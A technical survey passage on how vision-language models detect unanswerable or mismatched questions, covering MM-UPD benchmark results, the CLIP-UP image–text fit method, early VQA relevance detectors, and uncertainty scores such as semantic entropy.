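Miyai and colleagues treat a model's ordinary accuracy on MMBench, with a prompt that asks only for a letter, as the upper limit of its dual accuracy. This is approximate, because the strict limit is the model's ordinary accuracy under the prompt used for the unsolvable questions, which can be slightly higher. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, for example, correctly answered 85.4% of the ordinary versions of the IVQD questions without the letter instruction and 84.8% with it.

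The measure also combines two skills, abstaining on bad inputs and answering ordinary questions. On IVQD questions, GPT-4o abstained correctly 90.2% of the time with no hint that abstaining was allowed, but its dual accuracy was 65.2%, mainly because it passed only 73.6% of the ordinary versions. The 73.6% doesn't separate wrong answers from needless refusals, so someone who only wants to detect bad inputs can't tell how many false alarms to expect.

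### Results when the prompt doesn't mention abstaining

In the base setting, the model receives the image, the question and the options, with no sign that it may reject them. The table gives percentages, and its first column shows accuracy on the AAD set's ordinary questions with the letter-only prompt.

| Model | Ordinary questions | AAD, dual | IASD, dual | IVQD, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.4 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
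| CogVLM2-19B | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 84.4 | 11.5 | 19.7 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7 | 32.2 | 46.1 | 71.1 |
| InternVL2-40B | 91.1 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 42.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3 | 50.5 | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4V | 80.0 | 52.4 | 60.2 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 45.6 | 56.1 | 65.2 |

Several open models almost never abstained. CogVLM2 answered 84% of the ordinary questions correctly but got none of the AAD pairs right. Even GPT-4V, the best of the 22 models on AAD in this setting, failed on nearly half the pairs.

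Miyai and colleagues emphasize that MMBench scores hardly predict MM-UPD scores. Without a hint, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and dual accuracy across the models was 0.26 for AAD, 0.27 for IASD and 0.15 for IVQD. It rose to between 0.63 and 0.65 when the prompt explained how to abstain. Some of that rise is due to the metric, since dual accuracy includes success on ordinary questions. Still, the rise suggests that many capable models did badly without a hint because they did not treat refusal as a possible response.

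The other main finding is a large gap between closed and open models, which Miyai and colleagues attribute partly to the closed models' refusal training. The gap was already narrowing in their results. LLaVA-NeXT-34B outperformed GPT-4o on AAD without a hint, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, outperformed every closed model on IVQD in all three prompt settings.

In the base setting, a model that chooses an option when the right answer is missing may still have noticed the problem. A person taking such a test may well choose the closest option, because the multiple-choice format seems to demand a choice. Miyai and colleagues say that such a model lacks true understanding, which goes further than the evidence. This objection is weaker for IASD, where no option is close. Asked about the type of scene and given a list of positions as the options, one model replied that the scene was best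 categorized as "top-right".

### Adding an option

The second setting adds "None of the above" to the options for AAD and IASD, and "The image and question are irrelevant" for IVQD. The ordinary versions get the same extra option, so its presence doesn't reveal which questions are unsolvable.

This helped most models that had never abstained. On AAD, dual accuracy rose from 0.7% to 38.8% for LLaVA-1.5 and from zero to 46.1% for CogVLM2. But LLaVA-NeXT-34B's dual accuracy fell from 50.5% to 29.9% on AAD and from 48.9% to 22.6% on IASD.

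This setting also tells the model to answer directly with a letter, and that instruction, rather than the extra option, may have harmed LLaVA-NeXT-34B. It prevents the model from describing the picture and naming the missing answer, which would have counted as correct. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the same instruction improves accuracy on ordinary questions but lowers it on unsolvable ones. LLaVA-NeXT-34B's results fit this pattern, since its ordinary accuracy rose by nearly 12 points while its accuracy on AAD questions halved. Testing the extra option without the letter instruction would show which change was responsible.

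### Adding an instruction

The third setting keeps the same options but adds an instruction to the prompt. For AAD and IASD, the instruction is to answer "F. None of the above" if all the options are incorrect. For IVQD, it is to give a similar reply if the image is irrelevant. The next table shows how three models gained one kind of accuracy and lost the other on the AAD set. The first two columns of figures are again weighted averages of the published results by ability.

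| Model and setting | Ordinary questions | AAD questions | Dual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, no hint | 72.4 | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, added option | 84.1 | 30.1 | 29.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, instruction | 67.6 | 77.6 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4V, no hint | 74.6 | 63.3 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4V, added option | 73.4 | 60.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4V, instruction | 65.2 | 82.7 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, no hint | 80.2 | 52.3 | 45.6 |
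| GPT-4o, added option | 79.8 | 66.5 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o, instruction | 75.9 | 72.4 | 59.3 |

The instruction made all three models abstain more often on AAD questions but lowered their accuracy on ordinary ones. GPT-4V gained 19 points on AAD questions and lost 9 on ordinary ones. Its dual accuracy rose by only 4 points, so a user who mostly asks answerable questions might prefer the plain prompt.

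The best prompt depends on the model. The instruction was better than the added option for InternVL2-40B on AAD (67.9% against 55.9%) but much worse for the smaller InternVL2-8B (34.0% against 56.0%). The instruction also lowered the score of LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the smallest model tested, from 22.2% with no hint to 0.1%. Anyone relying on such a prompt therefore needs answerable and unanswerable questions to test it on, which amount to a small reference set.

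### Misreading the picture or failing to decline

A model can fail an AAD question because it misreads the image or because it reads the image correctly and picks a wrong option anyway. To separate these causes, Miyai and colleagues put the answer in the prompt. A typical item states that the number of cows is three and asks for the best match among two, four, eight and "None of the above". The model can answer without interpreting the image, as long as it recognizes that three isn't listed.

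GPT-4o passed in most of the ability categories, and InternVL2 did fairly well. LLaVA-NeXT-13B, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL did very badly. These models apparently couldn't reliably reject a list of answer options even when they had been told the answer, so a better image encoder alone would not have fixed them.

The paired results only partly support Miyai and colleagues' conclusion that the next challenge for GPT-4o is image understanding. GPT-4o passed 80.2% of the ordinary questions in the AAD set and got both versions right in 45.6% of pairs. So when the correct option was removed, it failed about 43% of the questions it had passed, even though it had understood those images well enough to find the answer in every rotation of the options.

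One explanation is that choosing the best of four options takes less exact perception than ruling out the three wrong ones. GPT-4o correctly said that a picture contained two cows when "two" was among its options, but said one when "two" was removed. It also said that some broccoli was at the bottom left of a picture, but changed its answer to the bottom right when the bottom-left option was removed.

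Other failures look more like a bias toward choosing a listed answer even when none fits. Better vision would not have prevented two such mistakes by GPT-4o. Shown a spider and a fly, it wrote that the relationship was predatory, called predation a type of competition, and chose "competitive relationships". In a question about two pairs of magnets, it reasoned that the force was greater in Pair 2 but selected the statement that the force was smaller in Pair 2, although "None of the above" was available.

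Miyai and colleagues also tested two ways of making a model reason longer. Chain-of-thought prompting adds "Let's think step by step" to the question. In self-reflection, the model receives its own answer and labels it true or false. An answer labeled false counts as withdrawn. The table shows dual accuracy.

| Model and problem type | No hint | Chain of thought | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
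| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, AAD | 17.8 | 42.8 | 37.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, AAD | 4.5 | 37.9 | 27.6 |
| InternVL2-8B, AAD | 28.5 | 29.0 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o, AAD | 45.6 | 47.7 | 55.2 |
| InternVL2-8B, IVQD | 28.4 | 14.9 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4o, IVQD | 65.2 | 57.2 | 57.9 |

They had predicted that these methods would help models whose weakness was in language, and the two LLaVA models did improve the most. But self-reflection also raised GPT-4o and InternVL2-8B by about ten points on AAD, so improvement is not clear evidence of a weakness in language. Self-reflection again made models withdraw some answers to ordinary questions, and GPT-4o's ordinary accuracy in the AAD set fell from 80.2% to 69.8%. On IVQD, GPT-4o already abstained nine times in ten, so it had little room to improve, and withdrawing answers to ordinary questions lowered its total score.

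### Training a model on unsolvable questions

If prompts are unreliable, one could train the model to abstain. Miyai and colleagues did this with two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT, using questions from A-OKVQA, an image question-answering dataset that doesn't overlap with MM-UPD. They made AAD, IASD and IVQD versions of these questions by changing them in the same ways as the benchmark does. The target answer was "I cannot answer" when the list had no rejection option and "None of the above" or its equivalent when it did. They trained with LoRA, which adds a small number of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

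Including more unsolvable examples in the training mix made the models abstain more often and do worse on ordinary questions. The best balance was a mix of 60% ordinary, 20% AAD and 20% IVQD examples. A total of 10,000 examples was enough. The next table compares the tuned models with untuned models given the instruction.

| Model and problem type | Instruction, dual | After tuning, dual | Ordinary accuracy, before → after tuning |
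|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, AAD | 38.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 → 68.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, IASD | 57.8 | 60.0 | 73.2 → 65.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, IVQD | 54.2 | 59.6 | 71.3 → 67.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, AAD | 55.2 | 63.8 | 84.3 → 78.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, IASD | 61.9 | 73.3 | 80.2 → 74.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, IVQD | 72.5 | 70.2 | 80.9 → 74.7 |

Tuning was better than the instruction in five of the six comparisons, but ordinary accuracy fell by four to eight points. Miyai and colleagues warn that tuning may also make the model worse at unrelated tasks, and they advise against it for a general-purpose assistant. The untuned models' scores in this experiment differ from those in the main results, by almost eight points in one case, so the smaller gains deserve little weight.

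The recipe contains no IASD examples because of a separate experiment on transfer. Miyai and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-34B on ordinary questions plus one type of unsolvable question, then tested it on all three types. Each table cell gives dual accuracy, with accuracy on the unsolvable questions alone in brackets.

| Training data besides ordinary questions | Tested on AAD | Tested on IASD | Tested on IVQD |
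|---|---|---|---|
| AAD | 66.5 (73.9) | 72.9 (96.4) | 51.7 (63.8) |
| IASD | 45.2 (46.7) | 74.4 (96.1) | 26.7 (32.0) |
| IVQD | 52.1 (55.8) | 72.2 (94.7) | 73.6 (95.8) |

Every kind of training taught the model to reject irrelevant options, but training on irrelevant options (IASD) did little to teach it to reject other unanswerable questions. The IASD-trained model rejected 96.1% of irrelevant lists but fewer than half of the lists that merely lacked the right answer. On AAD and IVQD, it also had lower dual accuracy than the untuned model with no hint, which scored 53.2% and 53.4%.

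Miyai and colleagues explain that IASD is a simpler form of AAD, since both lack the correct answer. The drop below the untuned model needs a further explanation. In the IASD training data, the right response is to refuse when the options are off-topic and to answer when they are on-topic, so a model can learn this rule from the text alone. A model following the rule would answer an AAD question about a dog on a beach, because the options "grass" and "snow" are on-topic. It would also answer an IVQD question, because the question and options match. The training may thus have taught the model to ignore the picture when deciding whether to refuse.

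The same shortcut could raise scores on the benchmark itself, and the later VAD-R study found that text alone predicts many MM-UPD labels. The results suggest that artificial mismatches used to train a detector should include pairs that differ only in the image. IVQD includes such pairs, which may be why training on it also helped on IASD.

### Mismatches outside the benchmark

MM-UPD covers only some kinds of unanswerable question. For instance, none of its three types covers the question about the closed cupboard, because that question fits its kitchen photo well. The IVQD images are also chosen at random, so they usually have little to do with the question. A user who attached the wrong photo from the same holiday would create a much subtler mismatch.

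The benchmark leaves out hard questions too. In a trial with 459 AAD questions from MMMU, a university-level test, GPT-4o answered only 27.5% of the ordinary versions correctly with the letter-only prompt. Its dual accuracy was 15.5% with no hint, 8.9% with an added option and 23.7% with an instruction. Miyai and colleagues chose not to use MMMU because a model that can't solve the ordinary question may pick a wrong option for lack of knowledge, which is weak evidence of whether it can decline.

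That is a sound reason to keep such questions out of the main score, but users most need a model to abstain when questions are difficult. Miyai and colleagues define another measure that could help. It is based on the questions a model answers correctly with the letter-only prompt, and gives the share for which the model also gets both versions of the pair right. On MM-UPD this measure ranks models much as dual accuracy does, with rank correlations of about 0.93 or higher, because the models' ordinary accuracies are similar. On MMMU it would remove most of the effect of models not knowing the answers and still leave about 126 questions for GPT-4o.

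## CLIP-UP and separate measures of whether image and text fit

In MM-UPD, the LVLM has to detect when the image, question and options don't fit together. A separate model could instead measure the fit and pass the result to the LVLM. Researchers built simpler detectors of this kind for VQA systems years before LVLMs existed.

### Early detectors of irrelevant questions

Early VQA systems picked an answer from a fixed list no matter what the user asked. Ray, Christie and colleagues (2016), in *Question Relevance in VQA*, give the example of a system that answers "fire hydrant" when asked for the capital of Argentina. They trained detectors for two kinds of irrelevant question. Non-visual questions, like the one about Argentina, have nothing to do with any picture. A network given only the parts of speech of the question's words recognised them with 92% accuracy. False-premise questions ask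 about something the picture lacks, such as what the girl is wearing when there is no girl.

Their best false-premise detectors generated a caption or a question from the picture and compared it with the user's question. They reached about 74% accuracy, averaged over relevant and irrelevant questions, where guessing gives 50%. Detectors that used the VQA system's uncertainty about its answer reached only 60% to 64%.

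The irrelevant questions in this work were artificial. Ray and colleagues paired pictures with random questions and asked people which pairs made sense, and *Question Relevance in Visual Question Answering* (2018) also took questions from other images. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead collected 31,173 real questions that blind people asked aloud about photos they had taken with their phones. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the ten people who tried to answer said that the question was unanswerable or the image unsuitable.

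Gurari and colleagues tested the only relevance detector then publicly available, published by Mahendru and colleagues in 2017. It also compares the question with a generated caption. Its average precision was 30.6%. A random ranking scores roughly the share of unanswerable questions, so the detector performed close to chance on these photos. A model trained on VizWiz photos and questions reached 71.7%, and one that received only the photos reached 64%. Many of the problems, such as blur or a finger over the lens, were apparently visible without the question.

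### How CLIP-UP measures fit

Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025), in *CLIP-UP*, use a variant of CLIP, which compares a picture with a sentence directly, so the method needs no caption. For a multiple-choice question it works as follows:

1. A program separates the question from the options and joins the question to each option in turn, for example "What is the dog lying on? Sand".
2. A text encoder turns each of these texts into a vector, and an image encoder does the same for the picture. Each vector has 768 numbers.
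3. The program multiplies the image vector v_I by each text vector vᵢ, component by component, to get a "correlation vector" uᵢ = v_I ⊙ vᵢ.
4. It joins four correlation vectors end to end, and a linear layer converts these 3,072 numbers into one vector of the size the LVLM uses for a token.
5. The LVLM receives this vector along with the picture and the prompt, and generates its reply as usual.

The components of a correlation vector add up to the ordinary similarity score, and they also show how much each dimension contributes to it. For example, the text vectors (1, 0) and (−0.28, 0.96) both have a similarity of 0.6 to the image vector (0.6, 0.8). Their correlation vectors are (0.6, 0) and (−0.168, 0.768), which a linear layer can distinguish.

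An open-ended question has no answer options, so the program computes a single correlation vector from the image and the question, and a second linear layer converts it.

The encoders come from Structure-CLIP, a variant of CLIP designed to distinguish sentences with similar structures but different meanings. This matters because the texts in step 1 are identical except for the last few words. Structure-CLIP's weights are not public, so Vardi and colleagues reproduced it by training CLIP further on captioned photographs.

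An LVLM already receives the picture and the question, and many LVLMs use a CLIP image encoder. Vardi and colleagues suggest that the added vector still helps because LVLMs usually take features of separate image patches from an earlier layer of the encoder. CLIP-UP instead uses the final summary of the whole picture, which CLIP was trained to match to text.

### A worked example

The table uses the earlier question about the dog on the beach, with sand, grass, snow and a sofa as the options. The similarity values are invented.

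| Input | Question alone | Best-matching option | Question with that option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo, all four options | 0.25 | Sand | 0.30 |
| Photo of a bridge, same question and options | 0.11 | Sand | 0.13 |
| Dog photo, "sand" removed | 0.25 | Grass | 0.27 |
| Dog photo, "How many shells are beside the dog?" | 0.24 | Three (correct) | 0.25 |

A cut-off of 0.20 on either measure rejects the bridge and accepts both valid questions, but it also accepts the question without "sand". Similarity to the question alone can't detect the missing option, because neither the picture nor the question has changed. The best remaining option still scores 0.27, because a sentence about a dog lying on grass mostly fits a picture of a dog lying outdoors.

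Raising the last column's cut-off to 0.28 would detect the missing option, but it would also reject the question about shells, which has a correct answer that CLIP matches only weakly.

CLIP-UP applies no cut-off of this kind. The LVLM can combine the added vector with what it extracts from the image, so it may be right in cases where a judgment based only on the similarities would be wrong.

### Training and use

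In the basic version, training changes only the linear layer and leaves the encoders and the LVLM fixed. The target reply is the correct option for an answerable question and "I cannot answer" for an unanswerable one. For the multiple-choice layer, a warm-up round pushes the vectors of answerable and unanswerable questions apart. Training this layer for LLaVA-1.5-7B took 23 minutes on two consumer graphics cards.

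The multiple-choice training set has 699 pairs, each with an answerable question and an unanswerable variant. It covers all three MM-UPD problem types, with 263 pairs for absent answers (AAD), 159 for incompatible answer sets (IASD) and 277 for incompatible visual questions (IVQD). Some questions come from existing datasets. In other cases, GPT-4o mini generated questions or incorrect answers based on captioned photographs, and the team checked the results by hand. The open-ended layer uses 650 pairs from TDIUC, an older VQA dataset with a category of absurd questions.

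A second version of CLIP-UP also adds LoRA weights to the language model. Ordinary LoRA adds the product BA of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. CLIP-UP's version adds

ΔW = B(P′(u) + C)A,

where u contains the correlation vectors, P′ is a learned projection that turns them into a small square matrix, and C is a learned matrix that does not depend on the input. The change to the model therefore differs from one question to the next. This makes generation slower, at 0.075 seconds per token compared with 0.045 for the original LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.052 for the basic version.

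At test time, a simple program selects which layer to use. If the prompt contains "A." and "B.", the program treats it as multiple choice. Otherwise it checks for a question mark. If there is none, as in "Tell me what is in the closed cupboard", it would add no vector and the LVLM would behave as before.

### Results for each type of mismatch

Vardi and colleagues tested six open LVLMs, the newest from 2025, on MM-UPD. The table gives percentages for two of them. The AAD, IASD and IVQD columns show accuracy on unsolvable questions, and the last two columns are averages over the three problem types.

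| Model and method | AAD | IASD | IVQD | Ordinary questions | Dual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no hint | 1.7 | 19.7 | 0.3 | 66.3 | 4.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, instruction | 33.9 | 65.2 | 31.7 | 65.9 | 31.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary LoRA | 56.3 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 62.6 | 50.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLIP-UP | 67.7 | 90.6 | 82.6 | 59.7 | 51.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLIP-UP with LoRA | 71.7 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 60.7 | 53.1 |
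| InternVL3-8B, no hint | 37.1 | 52.8 | 43.5 | 86.3 | 39.5 |
| InternVL3-8B, instruction | 59.9 | 92.4 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 70.4 |
| InternVL3-8B, ordinary LoRA | 66.3 | 94.6 | 85.4 | 86.3 | 71.6 |
| InternVL3-8B, CLIP-UP | 80.0 | 96.3 | 96.6 | 84.1 | 77.6 |
| InternVL3-8B, CLIP-UP with LoRA | 80.5 | 98.0 | 94.1 | 85.8 | 79.2 |

AAD is the hardest type for CLIP-UP on all six models, as the worked example suggests. It is also where CLIP-UP improves most over ordinary LoRA for these two models. CLIP-UP with LoRA had the best dual accuracy on every model, but its lead over ordinary LoRA ranged from 0.5 points on LLaVA-NeXT-13B to 8.6 on Phi-3.5-Vision.

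Part of CLIP-UP's lead could come from the training data. The ordinary LoRA models used the recipe of Miyai and colleagues, which has 10,000 examples but no IASD questions. Vardi and colleagues also trained ordinary LoRA on their own data for LLaVA-1.5-7B and got a dual accuracy of 47.0%. So CLIP-UP was still ahead with the same training data, at least for that model.

The drop in ordinary accuracy varies a lot. Phi-3.5-Vision's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 61.0% with the basic version and to 70.2% with LoRA, while the strongest model, Ovis2-16B, lost almost nothing with LoRA. Vardi and colleagues also report how often the models refuse, which dual accuracy does not show. With CLIP-UP and LoRA, Ovis2-16B refused 94% of the unanswerable questions and 2% of the answerable ones. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 90% and 13%.

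They argue that some of the lost accuracy did not reflect real understanding, because the original models may have found answers by eliminating unlikely options. There is some evidence for this. When Ovis2-16B was shown one cat and given the options two, three and four, it wrote that there was only one cat and chose "two" as the closest option. But choosing the closest option is harmless when the right one is listed, so a user who gets a refusal instead has still lost a correct answer.

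Users can adjust the balance by mixing the added vector with random noise. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a mix of 70% vector and 30% noise raised ordinary accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered dual accuracy by 3.8 points. A small change in the mix can have a large effect. Raising the vector's share from 50% to 60% increased dual accuracy from 3.0% to 28.8%. Choosing the mix also requires labelled questions.

### How much the similarities contribute

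Vardi and colleagues tested whether the image–text comparison matters by changing the linear layer's input and retraining the layer for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows dual accuracy.

| Input to the linear layer | AAD | IASD | IVQD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added vector | 1.6 | 12.7 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| The same constant for every question | 43.1 | 49.5 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| Four similarity scores | 42.4 | 54.6 | 46.6 | 47.9 |
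| Correlation vectors from ordinary CLIP | 35.0 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 39.0 |
| Correlation vectors from Structure-CLIP | 47.8 | 54.7 | 51.1 | 51.2 |

A constant vector, which carries no information about the picture or the question, raises dual accuracy by about 40 points, and the correlation vectors add another six. The LVLM must already have been able to detect many of the mismatches, and the constant vector led it to act on them. Vardi and colleagues accept a version of this explanation but still describe the similarities as a key factor, which seems too strong given these numbers.

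Ordinary CLIP did worse than the constant, so a poor measure of fit can be more harmful than none.

They also tested the correlation vectors without the LVLM, by training a simple classifier on them to decide whether each question was answerable. The classifier accepted only 46% of the ordinary questions. When LLaVA-1.5-7B supplied the answers, dual accuracy was 25.3%.

This classifier caught 99.6% of the AAD questions, supposedly the hard ones, but only 63.9% of the IASD questions. The number of options probably explains the gap. CLIP-UP always uses four correlation vectors and fills any empty place with one computed from blank text. Deleting the correct answer from a four-option question leaves an empty place, so the classifier could have learned to treat blanks as a sign that a question is unanswerable. Vardi and colleagues shortened some training questions, but probably too few to prevent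 this.

The same clue may account for part of CLIP-UP's gain on AAD. Replacing the correct option with another wrong one, instead of deleting it, would keep the number of options the same and show how much the clue matters.

### Dependence on labelled mismatches

CLIP-UP needs no sample of normal images, but it does need labelled examples of the mismatches it should catch. When Vardi and colleagues trained the basic version only on IVQD pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B abstained on 88.2% of IVQD questions but 23.1% of AAD questions. When they trained it only on AAD pairs, the model abstained on 53.9% of IVQD questions and 87.4% of AAD questions, compared with 67.7% of AAD questions after training on all three types.

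Results on open-ended questions show a similar dependence. Ovis2-16B with CLIP-UP and LoRA abstained on 99.8% of unanswerable questions in TDIUC, which also supplied the training pairs, but on 74.1% of those in RGQA, a benchmark whose questions were constructed differently.

The gains also shrink when the mismatch is subtle. TUBench contains questions that people edited slightly so that they still refer to the picture but have no answer. On its everyday photographs, the basic version raised Ovis2-16B's dual accuracy from 3.2% to 38.4%, but the LoRA version, which did better on MM-UPD, reached only 5.2%. LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 31.6% dual accuracy, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 73.2% to 44.8%. He and Chen (2026) later tested CLIP-UP in *From Knowing to Abstaining* and found it barely better than the untrained model on two benchmarks outside CLIP-UP's training data.

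### What image–text similarity cannot measure

Vardi and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP is weak at spatial relations and at linking attributes to the right objects. For example, it may confuse a red cup on a blue plate with a blue cup on a red plate. This is probably because CLIP is trained to match images with their captions within a batch, and the objects mentioned are usually enough to identify the right caption. CLIP is likely to struggle with counting and negation for the same reason, since "two dogs" and "three dogs" mention the same objects, as do "a dog with a collar" and "a dog without a collar".

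Structure-CLIP reduces the problem but does not remove it. LLaVA-1.5-7B with CLIP-UP and LoRA refused about 40% of MM-UPD's answerable logical-reasoning questions. One of these questions asks which letter on a map marks the territory of the ancient Maya, with options A to D. Adding a letter to the question gives CLIP almost no information about the picture. LLaVA-NeXT-13B answered this question correctly without CLIP-UP but incorrectly with it.

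Vardi and colleagues point out that a better encoder could fix such errors. It would not help with questions that suit the picture but ask for something the picture doesn't show. For example, any good measure of fit should give the question about the closed cupboard a high score. Several VizWiz questions are like this, including one about an expiry date that isn't visible in the photo. By contrast, "What is in this image?" has about the same weak similarity to every picture, and Vardi and colleagues do not expect CLIP-UP to help with it.

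## Detecting bad inputs from uncertainty in the model's answers

Measuring how well image and text fit can't reveal that the question about the closed cupboard has no answer. But a model that answers it has to guess, so it may assign its answer a low probability or give a different answer each time it is asked. Several detectors look for these signs of uncertainty and compute their scores without a reference set. A higher score means more uncertainty, and so a more suspicious input.

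### Token probabilities and self-judgement

The simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, which is the counterpart of maximum softmax probability in a classifier. If the answer consists of tokens a₁, …, a_T, its probability for an input x is

p(a | x) = Π_t p(a_t | x, a₁, …, a_{t−1}).

Long answers get low probabilities even if every token is likely. At 0.9 per token, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a ten-token answer about 0.35. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens corrects for this, and exponentiating the average gives 0.9 for both answers.

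Entropy also accounts for the tokens the model did not choose. At each step it equals −Σ_v p(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 nats if two tokens have probability 0.5 each, and 0.06 nats if their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

Both scores mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning, for example when a model gives "sofa" and "couch" similar probabilities. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the scores also can't separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input (an ambiguous question, for example), from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

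A third score, self-judgement, is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether its own answer is true, as in self-reflection. In *VL-Uncertainty*, Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024) found that LVLMs were severely overconfident when rating their own answers, usually giving high confidence even to wrong ones.

### Semantic entropy

Repeated answers give another way to measure uncertainty, and one that also works with closed models. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy for text-only language models. It has three steps:

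1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "sofa" and "couch" form one group.
3. The program computes the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of group c.

The original version estimates p(c) by adding up the model's probabilities for the answers in the group. A simpler version counts the answers. The table applies the simpler version to ten invented replies to the cupboard question.

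| Replies | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| "Plates" nine times, "tins" once | 0.33 |
| "Plates" four times, "tins" three times, "cups" three times | 1.09 |
| "Plates" ten times | 0 |

For the first row, the calculation is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33. The last row shows a weakness of the method. The model cannot determine what is in the cupboard, but it makes the same guess every time, so the guess looks as certain as an answer supported by the image.

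Semantic entropy was not designed to catch such cases. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed it to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception.

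Consistent errors also occur with images. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show a model a misleading picture of a bag, and it answers "pouch" every time. To study such errors, they took questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly. They measured how definite the model's internal representation of each image was by converting the image's last-layer vectors into probabilities over words. Although all the answers were wrong, semantic entropy was low when these probabilities were concentrated on a few words and high when they were spread out.

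One remedy is to use the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. *Semantic Energy* (2025) computes its score from the logits, so identical answers don't automatically count as certain. This requires access to the logits, which many closed models don't provide.

### Rewording the question and altering the picture

A model that gives the same guess ten times may still change it if the question or the picture changes slightly. Khan and Fu (2024) tested this with rewordings in *Consistency and Uncertainty*. In their method, a small question generator takes the image and the model's answer and writes up to five questions that should have that answer. The model then answers these questions, and the score is the share of replies that match the original answer.

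The generator isn't given the user's question, so many of its "rephrasings" are different questions. For the answer "water", it produced both "what is the man surfing on?" and "where is the surfboard?". Suppose a model guesses that a closed cupboard contains plates. If there are plates on the counter, the generator may produce a question about those instead, and the model's correct reply would make its guess about the cupboard look reliable.

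The results are now of historical interest because the main model, BLIP, was small and is very old. On ordinary questions, BLIP's own confidence identified wrong answers well, and rejecting the least certain 40% of answers removed nearly all the errors. On questions that need outside knowledge, which Khan and Fu call out-of-distribution, and on questions that people wrote to fool models, about 40% of the remaining answers were still wrong after BLIP rejected half.

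On the outside-knowledge questions, filtering by consistency let BLIP answer fewer questions than using confidence alone. At an error rate of 20%, it could answer 25% of the questions using confidence alone. Among the questions where the answers to all five rephrasings agreed, it could answer 44% at the same error rate, but that group held only about 40% of the questions, so this is about 18% of the whole set. The method is therefore mainly useful when a closed model doesn't report a confidence.

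VL-Uncertainty blurs the image to five degrees and uses a small language model to reword the question five times with increasing freedom. It pairs the blurred images with the reworded questions in order, from mildest to strongest, gets one answer from the vision-language model for each pair, and computes semantic entropy over the five answers. If the entropy is above 1, it labels the vision-language model's original answer as wrong.

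With five answers and natural logarithms, a 3–1–1 split has an entropy of 0.95 and a 2–2–1 split has an entropy of 1.05. The threshold of 1 therefore flags an answer unless at least three of the five answers have the same meaning.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten older LVLMs from 2023 and 2024. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet, a set of 218 open-ended questions, the method correctly labelled 82.11% of the answers as right or wrong, compared with 72.48% for plain semantic entropy. For InternVL2-8B on a set of college-level questions, the gain was only 0.24 points.

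The first result probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the blur settings, rewording settings and rewording model are the ones that did best on those same 218 questions. A larger rewording model lowered accuracy from 82.11% to 73.39%, and a slightly narrower range of blur lowered it to 74.31%.

Huy and colleagues object that the rewordings dominate the result. They combined several rewordings with several altered versions of each picture, grouped the answers by meaning, and checked what the answers in a group had in common. For Qwen2.5-VL, an average of 54.3% of the answers in a group came from the same rewording, and 38.8% came from the same version of the picture, so the score may measure sensitivity to phrasing more than doubt about the picture. VL-Uncertainty's results fit this explanation, since blurring alone raised accuracy by 4.58 points and rewording alone by 1.83.

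Their alternative, Visual Semantic Entropy, keeps the question fixed and alters only the picture. It groups the answers by meaning and measures how far apart the groups are, giving larger groups more weight. A split between "bag" and "pouch" therefore counts as less uncertain than an equal split between "bag" and "dog". Small alterations to the misleading bag picture produced the answers "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

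This approach is less promising for the question about the closed cupboard. Small changes to the photo don't reveal what is inside, so a model that answers "plates" because kitchens usually have them will probably give the same answer after each change.

### Conflict and ignorance in the last layer

All these scores treat uncertainty as one quantity. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into conflict, where pieces of evidence contradict each other, and ignorance, where there is little evidence. The method computes both from a single answer, without repeated sampling or extra training.

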